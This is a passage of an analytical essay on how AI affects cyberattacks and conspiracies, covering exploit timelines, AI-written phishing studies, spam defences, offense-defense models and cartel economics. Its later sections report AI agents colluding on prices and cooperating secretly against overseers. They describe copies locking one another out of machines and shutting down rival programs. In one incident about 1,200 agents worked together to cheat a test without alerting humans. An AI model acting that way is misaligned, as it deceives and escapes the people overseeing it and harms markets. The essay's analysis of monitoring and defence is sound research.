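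PaperCut's customers had four days to patch before this operator began. Users of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites whose server language is known, had less time. In August, security researchers working with an OpenAI project found two flaws that could let a stranger take over a server, and the PHP Foundation planned to publish the patches on 21 October. Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that on 17 October one of the company's decoys recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws. On 20 October, somebody leaked details on a public forum. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions.

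The number of attempts is a poor measure of harm, and Amazon could not tell whether the early ones would have worked on real systems. Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers compromised 24 firewalls and reached a network linked to the US government. The headline of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* suggests that the millions of attempts had not led to breaches on a similar scale. Many organisations, including French public bodies and the University of Vienna, took their websites offline until they could patch. This works however fast the attack is, but the owner loses the use of the site.

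Deciding on a fix was the slowest part of the defence. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, quotes the PHP Foundation's explanation that one of the flaws dated back to a security audit in 2024. The foundation's engineers knew of no way to take over a server with it, and they disagreed about how to repair it without breaking other people's software. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months. Faster detection or coding would not have settled that disagreement.

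Industry-wide surveys suggest that defenders have less time to respond, but they measure different intervals. Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report (2026) says that AI has compressed the security cycle "from days to minutes". *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds* (Blake, 2026) gives the report's median time from the discovery of a flaw to a working attack as under 24 hours. Security Affairs reported that an earlier edition put the average at 14 days, but counted from public announcement. The newsletter Analytics Drift cites a figure of minus seven days from the security company Mandiant, meaning that exploitation came on average a week before the patch. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for a long time can make an average negative, and attackers never exploit most flaws. The figures therefore describe the flaws that attackers chose, and an administrator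 cannot use them to estimate how long a typical flaw will go unexploited.

### Hutchins's objection

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped WannaCry in 2017, thinks the talk of attacks at "machine speed" is marketing. Hutchins's blog post *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) points out that attackers have automated their work for decades. In 1988, the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. WannaCry reached between 3 and 16 million computers, but Hutchins found a built-in off switch that kept it from encrypting most of them. An empty web server is likely to receive hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day. Language models are slow by comparison. WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting.

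Hutchins also doubts that most criminals want AI, because they can rent finished tools that work well enough. Hutchins thinks the defences that stop the fastest attacks are mostly old ones that work in advance and need no AI. Microsoft, which sells AI security products, agrees at least that defenders should move from reacting to incidents to reducing their exposure beforehand.

The PaperCut figures support Hutchins's point about the speed of spreading. Slammer infected an average of more than a hundred machines a second over its first ten minutes, while the AI agents compromised 78 organisations in their first hour. The web firewall that stopped the agents would have stopped a human attacker too. But Hutchins's examples all start once somebody has a working attack, so they give little information about how long it took to create one. They also don't settle whether owners will install defences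 in time. Slammer and WannaCry both exploited flaws that already had patches.

### The cost of patching in a hurry

Defenders can respond to faster attackers by patching faster, but this can cause outages even when no attack comes. Suppose an administrator can spend a day testing a patch before installing it. Testing removes a probability p of an outage that would do damage C, but leaves a probability q of a break-in during that day that would do damage L. Testing is worthwhile as long as pC is greater than qL. When attackers need less time to exploit a flaw, q rises, so more administrators will rightly skip the test, and some of them will have outages that testing would have prevented.

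A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike showed in July 2024 how large that break can be. CrowdStrike sent the update straight to its customers' machines because updates of that type were meant to counter new threats quickly. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Like Slammer, the update did its damage before people could respond, but it came from a defender rather than an attacker.

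Patching teams also face a growing workload. Microsoft's November release covered 1,260 flaws, in what SANS Internet Storm Center's *Macfinger ClickFix campaign sends DownTheDRAIN infostealer for macOS* (2026) calls an "AI-induced patch surge". *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes a team that spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits for the PHP flaws and found that many of the exploits did not work. Attackers can lengthen t(detect) and t(decide) without breaking in anywhere, because defenders have to examine failed attacks too.

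### Inventing an attack and spreading one

Since 2003, attacks have been able to spread faster than people can react, and AI has begun to shorten the time needed to invent them.

| Attack | First attack relative to the patch | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| SQL Slammer, 2003 | 6 months after | Over 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 2 months after | Worldwide within a day |
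| PaperCut campaign, 2026 | 4 days after | 440 servers in about 31 hours |
| PHP flaws, 2026 | First known attempt 4 days before | Millions of attempts within about a day of the patch |

Four famous cases are too few to show a trend, and attackers have long exploited unpatched flaws. Stuxnet, for example, used several that nobody had reported. Amazon could not establish where the first person to try the PHP flaws got the information, so that person may have heard about them from someone else. The PaperCut campaign is better evidence because GreyNoise could follow the work from an empty folder to a working attack. Skilled people have sometimes turned a patch into an exploit within a day too, but few people can do this, and they had to spend that day on one product.

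Faster exploit development turns patching from a structural defence into a reactive one. Slammer's speed made no difference to machines that had been patched at any time in the preceding six months. But if an attacker needs only four hours to turn a published patch into an exploit, defenders have to install the patch before the exploit is ready. Adkins and colleagues expected that attackers would go further and look for new flaws during a break-in instead of months beforehand. The AI Security Institute's hardened network had no deliberately planted way in, but OpenAI models still entered it, which suggests that this is already possible when nobody is monitoring the network.

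Other structural defences do not require anyone to know the flaw in advance. At some of the 12 organisations that lost control of their networks, the PaperCut printing software was running with an administrator's rights over the whole network, so the attacker only had to add a new account to the list of administrators. Printing does not need those rights. Removing them before anyone found the flaw would have closed that route, however quickly the agents worked.

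## Scale: attacks once limited by the cost of human labour

The PaperCut agents gained access to hundreds of servers, but their operator did nothing more with many of them for days. One person can attend to only so many victims, and hiring help costs money. That limit has protected most internet users for decades, including people who ignore security advice.

An attacker who wants money gains from an attack only if

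p × G > c,

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain from a success and c is the cost of an attempt. In an invented example, an attack has a 1% chance of bringing in $500, so it earns $5 on average. If each attempt takes $20 of somebody's time, the attacker loses $15 on it. If software can make the same attempt for five cents, the attacker makes $4.95. The victim is no richer or more careless than before, but has become worth attacking.

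### Why targeted attacks stayed rare

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) uses the cost of human labour to explain why most people neglect security precautions and yet escape regular harm. The internet then had about two billion users, so even two million attackers would have had a thousand potential victims each. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds little to the total cost. A worm is scalable, and so is an identical email to a million people. Spear phishing was not, because somebody had to research each target. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which might open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Some frauds are scalable only at first. An email from a supposed Nigerian prince costs almost nothing to send, but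 the fraudster has to persuade each person who answers it individually.

Herley shows that an attacker with expensive methods has difficulty picking the right victims. Suppose a fraction d of the population is worth attacking, and a fraction T of attacks must succeed to cover the costs. The attacker needs a visible sign, such as a job or an address, that is at least T/d times as common among people worth attacking as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must succeed, T/d is 500. By Herley's figures, a mammogram is positive only about 14.5 times as often in women with breast cancer as in women without it, even though doctors have had decades and millions of cases to improve it. Most people who would have fallen for a targeted attack therefore never received one. Herley had already argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*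 (2010) that such an attacker does best by ignoring almost everyone and pursuing the few whose wealth is both large and visible.

When attempts are cheap enough, the attacker no longer needs to select targets. An attempt breaks even when the target's chance of losing the money, T, equals the cost of the attempt divided by the gain (c/G). With a gain of $500 and a cost of $20, T is 4%. If only one person in 10,000 would lose the money, the attacker needs a sign that is 400 times as common among those people as in the whole population. At five cents an attempt, T falls to 0.01%, so the attacker breaks even by writing to people at random.

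Getting into an account is also easier than getting money out of it. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves use "money mules", people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on by a method that nobody can reverse. A mule is useful only once or twice before the bank starts cancelling transactions, and Herley considers recruiting mules the real limit on password theft. AI could help with recruitment, but each mule still has to be a person with a bank account. Ransomware gangs have since avoided this bottleneck by demanding cryptocurrency. Chainalysis, a company that traces such payments, estimates that victims paid them more than $1 billion in 2023. The bottleneck never applied to attackers who weren't after money. An intelligence service wants the files themselves, and an AI system seeking computing power could use a hijacked machine without selling anything.

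### Phishing emails written by AI

Language models have removed most of the labour from spear phishing. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for information about a person, wrote a profile and composed an email. Doing the same work by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes per target, or roughly $19 at average US pay. The tool did it for about four cents. The researchers tested the emails on 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, who thought they had signed up for a study of targeted marketing.

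Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a larger and more realistic experiment on 7,741 people as part of a university's phishing training. Their system started with only an email address and read the first five pages returned by a web search. Freely available models running on local machines then picked out facts about the person, wrote a profile and composed a message, all for about three cents. Other recipients got generic messages, and the researchers personalised emails by hand for a randomly selected group.

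| Share of recipients who clicked the link | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 12% | 3.9% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Written by people | 54% (one email for the whole group) | 24.2% (one email per recipient) |

The tie between AI and human experts in the earlier study is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts wrote a single email about research jobs for their whole group of about 25 people. In the later study, people wrote a separate email for each recipient and did more than twice as well as the AI, but they were also far more expensive. At the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, which Heiding and colleagues use for an attacker in a poorer country, 34 minutes of work costs about $3. With a click rate of 24.2%, that is nearly $13 per click, compared with about 30 cents for the AI emails. This comparison is rough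 because it combines figures from two studies, but the gap is large enough that even a considerable error would not close it.

Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for how often a click leads to a theft, so they used the median rate at which clicks become sales in legitimate marketing, 2.35%, and assumed that each theft brings in $136. An expert's email would earn about $1.73 for half an hour's work, which is less than the Russian wage. An AI email would earn about the same and cost five cents. Building the tool would cost around $16,000, so an attacker would need about 10,000 targets to break even, or 54,000 at the lowest rate they considered. They left out the work of turning a click into money, so the true profits would be smaller.

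Adding more personal detail to a phishing email seems to make it only slightly more convincing. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written phishing emails on a 100-point scale of how convincing they were, and the most personalised emails scored only 7.6 points higher than the least personalised. People rated these emails in a survey rather than reading them at work, but the result fits Czybik and colleagues' finding that the people most likely to click were those with a low to medium amount of public information about them. An attacker may not need to know much about someone, so deleting a few web pages about that person may not protect them.

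Long conversations with victims, Herley's other example of work that did not scale, have also become cheaper. In a romance-baiting scam, the fraudster builds an online relationship with the victim and then exploits it for money. According to *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), scam compounds use trafficked or coerced workers who each manage dozens of conversations, and most of the labour goes into gaining trust. In the study's experiment, participants trusted an AI partner more than human operators, and 46% complied with the AI's requests, compared with 18% for the humans.

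### Spam and its defences

Long before language models, spammers no longer needed much human labour, at least for sending messages. When a computer salesman advertised to several hundred users of the Arpanet in 1978, a colleague had to type in the addresses. By 2009, spammers were using botnets, networks of other people's infected computers, and security companies estimated that nearly nine emails in ten were spam.

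The earliest filters blocked particular senders and words, so spammers changed addresses and misspelled the words. In 2002, the programmer Paul Graham popularised filters that learn from examples. They count how often each word appears in a user's spam and in the user's ordinary mail, then combine the counts into a probability that a new message is spam. Spammers responded by adding passages of innocent text and by putting their advertisements into images. Large mail providers could also see the same campaign arriving in millions of inboxes, so if some users marked a message as spam, the provider could remove it from everyone else's inbox. Providers also started tracking the reputation of senders and checking whether the owner of a domain, the name after the @ sign, had authorised the message. Google says Gmail now blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Spam still makes up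 a little under half of all email, but few people see much of it, so spam filtering is a good example of defender parity.

In 2008, Kanich and colleagues measured how often spam led to a purchase by infiltrating part of a botnet called Storm and changing the links in its emails to point to a harmless copy of an online pharmacy. Receiving mail servers accepted only about a quarter of the nearly 350 million emails, and filters then caught some of those. The campaign produced 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700, or about $8 per million emails sent, so it was worth running only if sending a million emails cost less than that. An AI-personalised email at three cents costs nearly 4,000 times what an average Storm email earned. Such emails would be too expensive for selling pills to the whole internet, but they could pay for themselves where a success is worth far more, such as when the victim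 can approve a company's payments.

Spammers earned little for the trouble they caused. Herley cites estimates that the owners of a botnet behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 made $2.7 million from it, and that all spammers together took in tens of millions of dollars a year. Attempts to shut down spammers' machines had only temporary effects. In November 2008, network operators cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company that several botnets relied on. Spam fell by more than half almost overnight but recovered within months.

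In 2011, Levchenko and colleagues followed links in spam to online shops, placed more than 100 orders and traced where the money went. They found that the shops could easily get new domains and servers, but banks were harder to replace. Three banks handled the payments for 95% of the pharmaceuticals, counterfeit goods and software on sale, and a shop that lost its bank had to find another willing to take a risky customer. Companies whose products the shops copied began to place test orders themselves and complain to the card networks, which put pressure on the banks. In 2012, McCoy and colleagues found that persistent complaints could shut a seller out of card payments.

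Of all these defences, spotting copies of the same message depended most on the limits of a spammer's labour. Spammers did not have time to write a fresh email for every recipient, so a report from one person helped to protect the others. Matching the wording of messages is no longer reliable, but Heiding and colleagues go a little too far in arguing that language models make this kind of detection obsolete. Spammers have used software to vary their wording for years, and messages with different words may still share a link or a server.

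Sender reputation depends on the cost of a new identity, which is low, rather than the cost of writing. Heiding and colleagues estimate that filters start to reject a new domain after about 100 emails and that a replacement costs about a dollar, which adds one cent per email. Checks on whether a domain authorised a message work equally well against a human and an AI, but either could easily register a similar-looking domain. Banks were the defence that depended least on the cost of labour, because a spammer with a million writers would still have needed somewhere to receive card payments. That protection ends when the victim pays by a method that no bank can block, such as cryptocurrency.

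In the invented attack, a filter that blocks a fraction f of the emails cuts the average gain from $5 to (1 − f) × $5. At $20 an attempt, the attack loses money even without a filter. At five cents, the filter must block more than 99% of the emails to make the attack lose money, as labour costs once did. Gmail's 99.9% would be enough, but that figure covers all unwanted mail, much of it crude, and the rate for personalised messages could be lower.

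Botnets could send almost unlimited email, and defenders coped. Spam is therefore evidence that existing defences hold against any attacker, but only against high volume. No spammer could give millions of people individual attention, so we can learn little from spam about how well the same defences would work against an attacker who could.

### The risk of detection

Attackers may choose to attack fewer targets than they could. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* argues that each attempt gives the defender another chance to notice the method and block it. If each recipient has a 1% chance of reporting an email, the chance that nobody reports it is about 37% for 100 recipients and 0.004% for 1,000. One of the institute's panellists describes the same pattern in ransomware, where gangs all rush to use a cheap new exploit and attacks surge for a couple of weeks, then fall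 because few vulnerable victims remain.

This argument works well against an attacker who sends the same email to one company a thousand times. Golden Gate Institute acknowledges that it works less well if the attacker sends one email to each of a thousand companies that do not share their reports. AI can also give each email its own wording, pretext and sender, so a report protects other people only if the emails have something else in common. The institute expects AI to help attackers most when it improves the quality of attacks, since better attacks succeed more often without any increase in volume for defenders to notice.

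It also predicts that when AI automates one step of an attack, other steps will become bottlenecks. Someone still has to use the stolen passwords and launder the money, for example. This is a good reason to doubt that a hundred times as many phishing emails would mean a hundred times as many thefts, but it becomes weaker with each step that AI takes over. The PaperCut agents, for instance, did much more than gain initial access.

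### Searching for flaws

More labour also helps defenders, who can use it to find flaws in their own software. Garfinkel and Dafoe model this search in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* In their model, both sides look for flaws in the same program, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can therefore exploit only the flaws that it alone has found, which are called zero-days.

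In a simplified version, a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability q. The attacker alone then knows of

100 × q × (1 − q)

flaws on average. This is 9 when q is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.5, 9 when it is 0.9 and 1 when it is 0.99. At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Later, the defender has found nearly everything, and little remains for the attacker alone. If AI raised q from 0.1 for both sides, defenders would be worse off until it passed 0.9.

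The result depends on both sides improving together. If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker finds 90% of them but the defender only 50%, the attacker alone knows of 90 × 0.5 = 45. That is more than if both sides found the same share, whatever that share was, and organisations too poor to search their own systems may be in this position. Even a defender who finds as many flaws as the attacker may not be safe, because an attacker may need only one. If both sides found 99% of the flaws in a system with 10,000, the attacker alone would still know of 99.

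Garfinkel and Dafoe examine how far the result depends on their assumptions. If both sides use similar tools, they are more likely to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. If they find exactly the same flaws, the attacker has no zero-days. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. In reality, developers keep writing code, so the defender has to find flaws faster than they appear.

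The most doubtful assumption may be that finding a flaw closes it. The PHP developers knew about one of their flaws for a long time before they released a patch. Users also have to install patches. Suppose that both sides find 99 of the 100 flaws but users install only 80% of the patches. The attacker would then have about 21 usable flaws on the average machine instead of one. Automated search cannot lower that number unless people or programs also install the patches.

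### Where more search helps each side

In the model, the number of holes is limited and each repair is permanent, so a defender who searches hard enough can eventually plug them all. But some holes can only be watched. A hospital may know that an old scanner is insecure but be unable to replace it, so its staff monitor the scanner for strange behaviour. Suppose they have time to watch 20 of 100 such holes, and the attacker does not know which. An attacker who finds 10 holes will find about 8 of them unwatched, and one who finds 90 will find about 72. Once the hospital knows of more holes than it can watch, finding others does not help it, so AI would need to increase the number it can watch.

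Phishing is different again, because a defender cannot use up the supply of possible emails. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing to future work, but their missile defence example is a useful comparison. If a defender fires two interceptors at each missile, each with a 50% chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through. On average, that is 2.5 missiles in an attack of 10 and 25 in an attack of 100. The defender suffers ten times as many hits in the larger attack despite firing ten times as many interceptors. Similarly, a filter that misses one email in 1,000 lets through one from a batch of 1,000 and 1,000 from a batch of a million. This difference between kinds of attack helps to explain why *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* finds no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders.

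AI can also improve the filter. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to rate how suspicious emails were. It caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails in the test, the true rate of false alarms could have been above 10%, which is far too high for a working inbox.

Whether a better detector helps the defender in the long run depends on what it detects. If a buyer can test the quality of wool directly, a better test leaves the seller less room to cheat, because the only sure way to pass is to supply good wool. An email filter usually has to judge a message by its appearance, which doesn't determine whether the finance director really wrote it. A forger who can use the same filter can keep revising a message until it passes, so if both sides had a perfect judge of appearances, the attacker could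 produce perfect forgeries. Czybik and colleagues describe an earlier system that used this kind of revision, in which one model wrote phishing emails and a second criticised them until they no longer looked suspicious.

Defenders can avoid having to spot forgeries by checking a fact that the forger cannot change. An employee who receives an urgent request for payment can call the director on a number the company already has. A physical security key for logins works only at the web address where its owner registered it, so it does not work on a fake page, however convincing. Google began to require such keys in 2017 and said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had since lost a work account to phishing.

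## Coordination: conspiracies that human members betray

A criminal who hires a hundred helpers also takes on a hundred people who might talk to the police. Defenders have learned to exploit this, most systematically against cartels, which are groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Economists have used court records to study hundreds of cartels.

### Why cartel members cheat

Suppose two firms sell the same product. The table gives each firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars, with A's first.

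| | B keeps the agreement | B secretly undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 10, 10 | 1, 16 |
| A secretly undercuts | 16, 1 | 4, 4 |

In any single year, A earns more by undercutting, whatever B does. The agreement can survive only because the firms expect to meet again. If B responds to cheating by competing for ever, A gains $6 million once and then loses $6 million in every later year. Let δ be the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year. Keeping the agreement is worth 10/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 16 + 4δ/(1 − δ), so A keeps the agreement if

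δ ≥ (16 − 10)/(16 − 4) = 0.5.

Most healthy firms value next year's dollar at well over 50 cents, so this cartel looks easy to sustain. Real cartels are harder to sustain, mainly because members cannot see everything their partners do. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) explains that a firm whose sales fall may not know whether a partner has cheated or customers are simply buying less. If it starts a price war by mistake, all the members lose. A firm close to bankruptcy is also a poor partner, because it needs cash now and may not exist by the time the others retaliate. Adding members shrinks each one's share of the profits but hardly changes what a member can gain by cheating. A large customer can also tempt a member to break the agreement by offering a big enough order.

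Members deal with these problems by exchanging sales figures, dividing up territories and compensating partners who sell less than their share. But this takes records and meetings that employees have to attend. Mark Whitacre, an executive at the American company Archer Daniels Midland, confessed to the FBI about a worldwide cartel in lysine, an additive for animal feed, although his company had not chosen to. He secretly recorded some of its meetings for the FBI, and in 1995 the authorities broke up the cartel.

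### Rewarding the first to confess

A leniency programme spares the first cartel member to confess and punishes the rest. Suppose each firm in the example faces a $30 million fine, and two more years of the cartel would earn it $12 million more than competing would. Let p be the chance that its partner confesses first. Silence is then worth, on average,

12(1 − p) − 30p = 12 − 42p

million dollars. If confessing brings the full fine, silence is never worse. If the first to confess pays nothing, confessing is worth zero, which is better than silence as soon as p exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. With a fine of $90 million, the threshold falls to about 12%. A firm that would like the cartel to continue may therefore confess because it suspects its partner, and the partner can make the same calculation. None of this requires the authority to have any chance of finding the cartel by itself.

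Le Coq, Spagnolo and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which people behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. With leniency available, a high fine strongly deterred participants from forming cartels even when the chance of outside detection was zero. The experimenters attribute this mainly to distrust. Without leniency, the chance of detection mattered more, and some participants used low fines to punish partners who had cheated.

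Evidence from real markets is less clear. The United States had an ineffective leniency programme until 1993, when it made immunity automatic for the first firm to report a cartel before an investigation began and extended it to employees who cooperated. To judge the effect, researchers would like to know how many cartels existed before and after, but they see only the ones that authorities discover, as Harrington and Chang (2009) point out in *Birth and Death of Cartels*. A policy can change both how many cartels form and how many get caught, so a fall in convictions might mean fewer cartels or better-hidden ones.

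Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, modelled how better detection and better deterrence would each change the number of cases. Better detection should produce a burst of cases soon after the reform, and better deterrence should later bring the number below its old level. All federal cartel charges over a 20-year period were consistent with both predictions. However, Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, studied more than 500 cartels that the Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found that stronger amnesty had no significant effect on how soon cartels broke up, though it had some association with fewer forming. The economist Steffen Brenner found no sign that Europe's first programme, introduced in 1996, made collusion harder. Another estimate is that 80–90% of American leniency applications arrived after an investigation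 had started. Leniency seems to work largely by making members race to confess once an investigation has begun, and less by exposing cartels nobody suspected.

Betrayal is also slower than the simple theory suggests. Levenstein and Suslow's earlier study covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had found guilty since 1990. According to Zhou, in *Evaluating Leniency*, these cartels lasted eight years on average. About a third had a scheme for compensating members, and these were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, although retaliation may be as much a symptom of trouble as a cause. Cartels became more likely to end in any given year after 1995, when authorities began pursuing international cartels harder. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a wider review,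 concludes that many cartels survive. Some collapse within a year and others last for decades.

The average of these durations could be too high, because a cartel that falls apart after three months may leave too little evidence for a prosecution, or too low, because the most successful cartels may never be discovered. The cases do show that human conspirators can manage their distrust for years when the profits are good. Betrayal has given defenders useful help, but never enough for them to rely on it alone.

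Leniency depends on conspirators having separate interests and something to fear. Its record therefore gives little guidance about attackers who have neither.

### High prices without an agreement

Some AI systems can avoid the problem of betrayal by never making an agreement. In what economists call tacit collusion, competitors keep prices high by watching and responding to one another. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries actions and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each one in each situation. Two such programs set prices in a simulated market, with no way to send messages and no instruction to collude. They learned to charge more than competing firms would. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The programs had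 learned, without anyone planning it, the punishment that holds human cartels together.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, which would be impractical for any real shop. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes how Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that language models avoid that barrier because they are already trained. The researchers told models to pursue long-run profit in a simulated market, and prices rose above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Small, apparently innocent changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose. The models' written plans suggested that they avoided cutting prices partly to prevent a price war.

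Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar experiment with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched one another's prices to the penny when they couldn't communicate directly, by reading a public list.

Speed helps explain why no trust is needed. In the two-firm example, a firm that cheats unnoticed for a year gains $6 million, but one whose rival responds within a day gains only about $16,000. A program that checks prices every minute leaves almost nothing to gain from cheating. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that such programs are already common on Amazon's marketplace and other large platforms, although this does not mean they collude.

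Leniency is useless against tacit collusion, because there is no secret agreement to confess and, in most countries, no crime. Reading the programs' reasoning may not help much either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three firms. It measured separately whether a model stated its intentions honestly and whether its stated reasons drove its prices. The most collusive model openly stated an intention to cooperate, but its stated reasons did not match its behaviour. The model whose reasons matched best also kept prices above the competitive level, so an inspector could read an accurate account of a pricing decision and still miss the collusion.

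*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) observes that most of these experiments used simple markets and near-identical agents. Real competitors differ in their costs, information and software, and any of these differences could make it harder to settle on a common price. Tacit collusion also suits only certain tasks. Sellers can coordinate by watching prices because prices are public and every seller can see that higher ones benefit them all. People breaking into a bank have to divide the work and share what they find, which means sending messages that somebody might intercept.

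### A thousand agents on one task

AI agents can now divide work in large groups. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's technical report, people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

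Organisation was a large part of the difficulty. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. They succeeded on a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a shared map of the statements still to be proved. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) describes a second run, in which one agent led 999 helpers and no researcher directed them. The agents claimed tasks and left notes in an ordinary shared database instead of Prove2Me, and they finished in 28.7 hours. They had an easier start, since Anthropic gave them a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first run. Even so, it would be hard to find a thousand mathematicians who could join a project and finish it together that quickly.

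This removes a serious human limit for an attacker who can assign the work, but it is much weaker evidence that AI systems would conspire without being told to. Anthropic gave the agents their goal, their roles and a place to talk. A computer checked every proof, so the agents didn't have to trust one another. They had no reason to hide their messages, and none could have gained by betraying the rest. Conspirators have to find one another, agree on an aim that nobody assigned, and depend on promises that no software can verify.

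Agents with less support have often coordinated badly. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a computer game over 12 hours. The older models proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code, but few were accepted because the changes conflicted. Some newer models avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of one another's files. In another test, groups of four had to pool what each member knew to choose the better of two options. With most models, the group chose correctly only 17–36% of the time, although a single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Because models of similar age differ this much, one model's failure to coordinate is weak evidence about the next.

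### Would copies of a model betray one another?

Copies of an AI model might be more loyal to each other than human conspirators are. A firm in a cartel undercuts the others because it wants profit for itself. If two copies of a model have the same goal, neither gains by cheating the other. Copies may also need few messages to coordinate, since each can predict the others from what it would do itself. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their own branches of the code the same name.

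Similarity also affects how likely a conspiracy is to produce an informer. If each of ten human conspirators has an independent 5% chance of confessing in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With a hundred conspirators it is over 99%. But if AI copies would all make the same choice, the chance stays at 5% whether there are ten copies or a thousand. Large human conspiracies are fragile because people differ, so a conspiracy of copies might grow without becoming more likely to leak.

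The opposing argument is that copies give investigators opportunities that no human conspiracy does. Developers can put a model through the same conversation a thousand times, with small variations, and record every answer, which police cannot do with a suspect. They can send it an invitation to conspire that appears to come from another copy, or offer it a reward for reporting such an invitation, and a copy would have trouble telling a real invitation from a test. They can also examine the model's internal workings. Whatever they learn about one copy probably applies to the others, so an offer that persuades one to inform might persuade them all. The 5% in the example would then be the chance that all the copies inform and expose the conspiracy.

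These methods have limits. A model that recognises a test can behave well in it and conspire later. Developers can examine their own models, but a company under attack may not know which model the attacker is running or have access to it. Leniency relies on firms' fear of fines, but it is unclear what a copy of a model would fear or want enough to change sides.

Copies do not always have common aims, because an agent's goals depend on its instructions as well as its training. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model it tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Copies locked one another out of the machine, wrote scripts to shut down rival programs and disguised their own software as somebody else's. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma,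 which has the same structure as the cartel table, copies that could talk to one another all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed one another at the same time.

However, when Anthropic ran 120 of these conflicts for each model, 98% of those between copies of Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most of those between copies of two older models ended by force or not at all. In several runs, the Mythos copies organised a contest between their programs, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set. If a defender tries to divide copies by giving them conflicting instructions, more capable ones may notice the conflict and negotiate.

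The clearest case of cooperation without instruction is the hack that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, mostly copies of one unreleased model, worked together although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the rest. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did. Agents kept helping even when their runs were about to end, whereas cartel theory predicts that members with little time left will stop cooperating because nobody can punish them later.

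In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson suggests two reasons for caution in generalising from this. First, the agents probably found one another only because they were already looking for ways to cheat on a test, so those most likely to object may never have joined. Second, OpenAI thinks that training models to take orders from other agents made them more willing to defer to the group. If so, their loyalty came partly from training, and different training might weaken it. Anderson gives the example of Claude models that lied to competitors and formed illegal cartels while running a simulated vending-machine business. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and it disappeared in a later model that did not have that training. Anderson nevertheless expects copies of a model to fail together, and recommends monitoring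 agents with a different model, ideally from another family.

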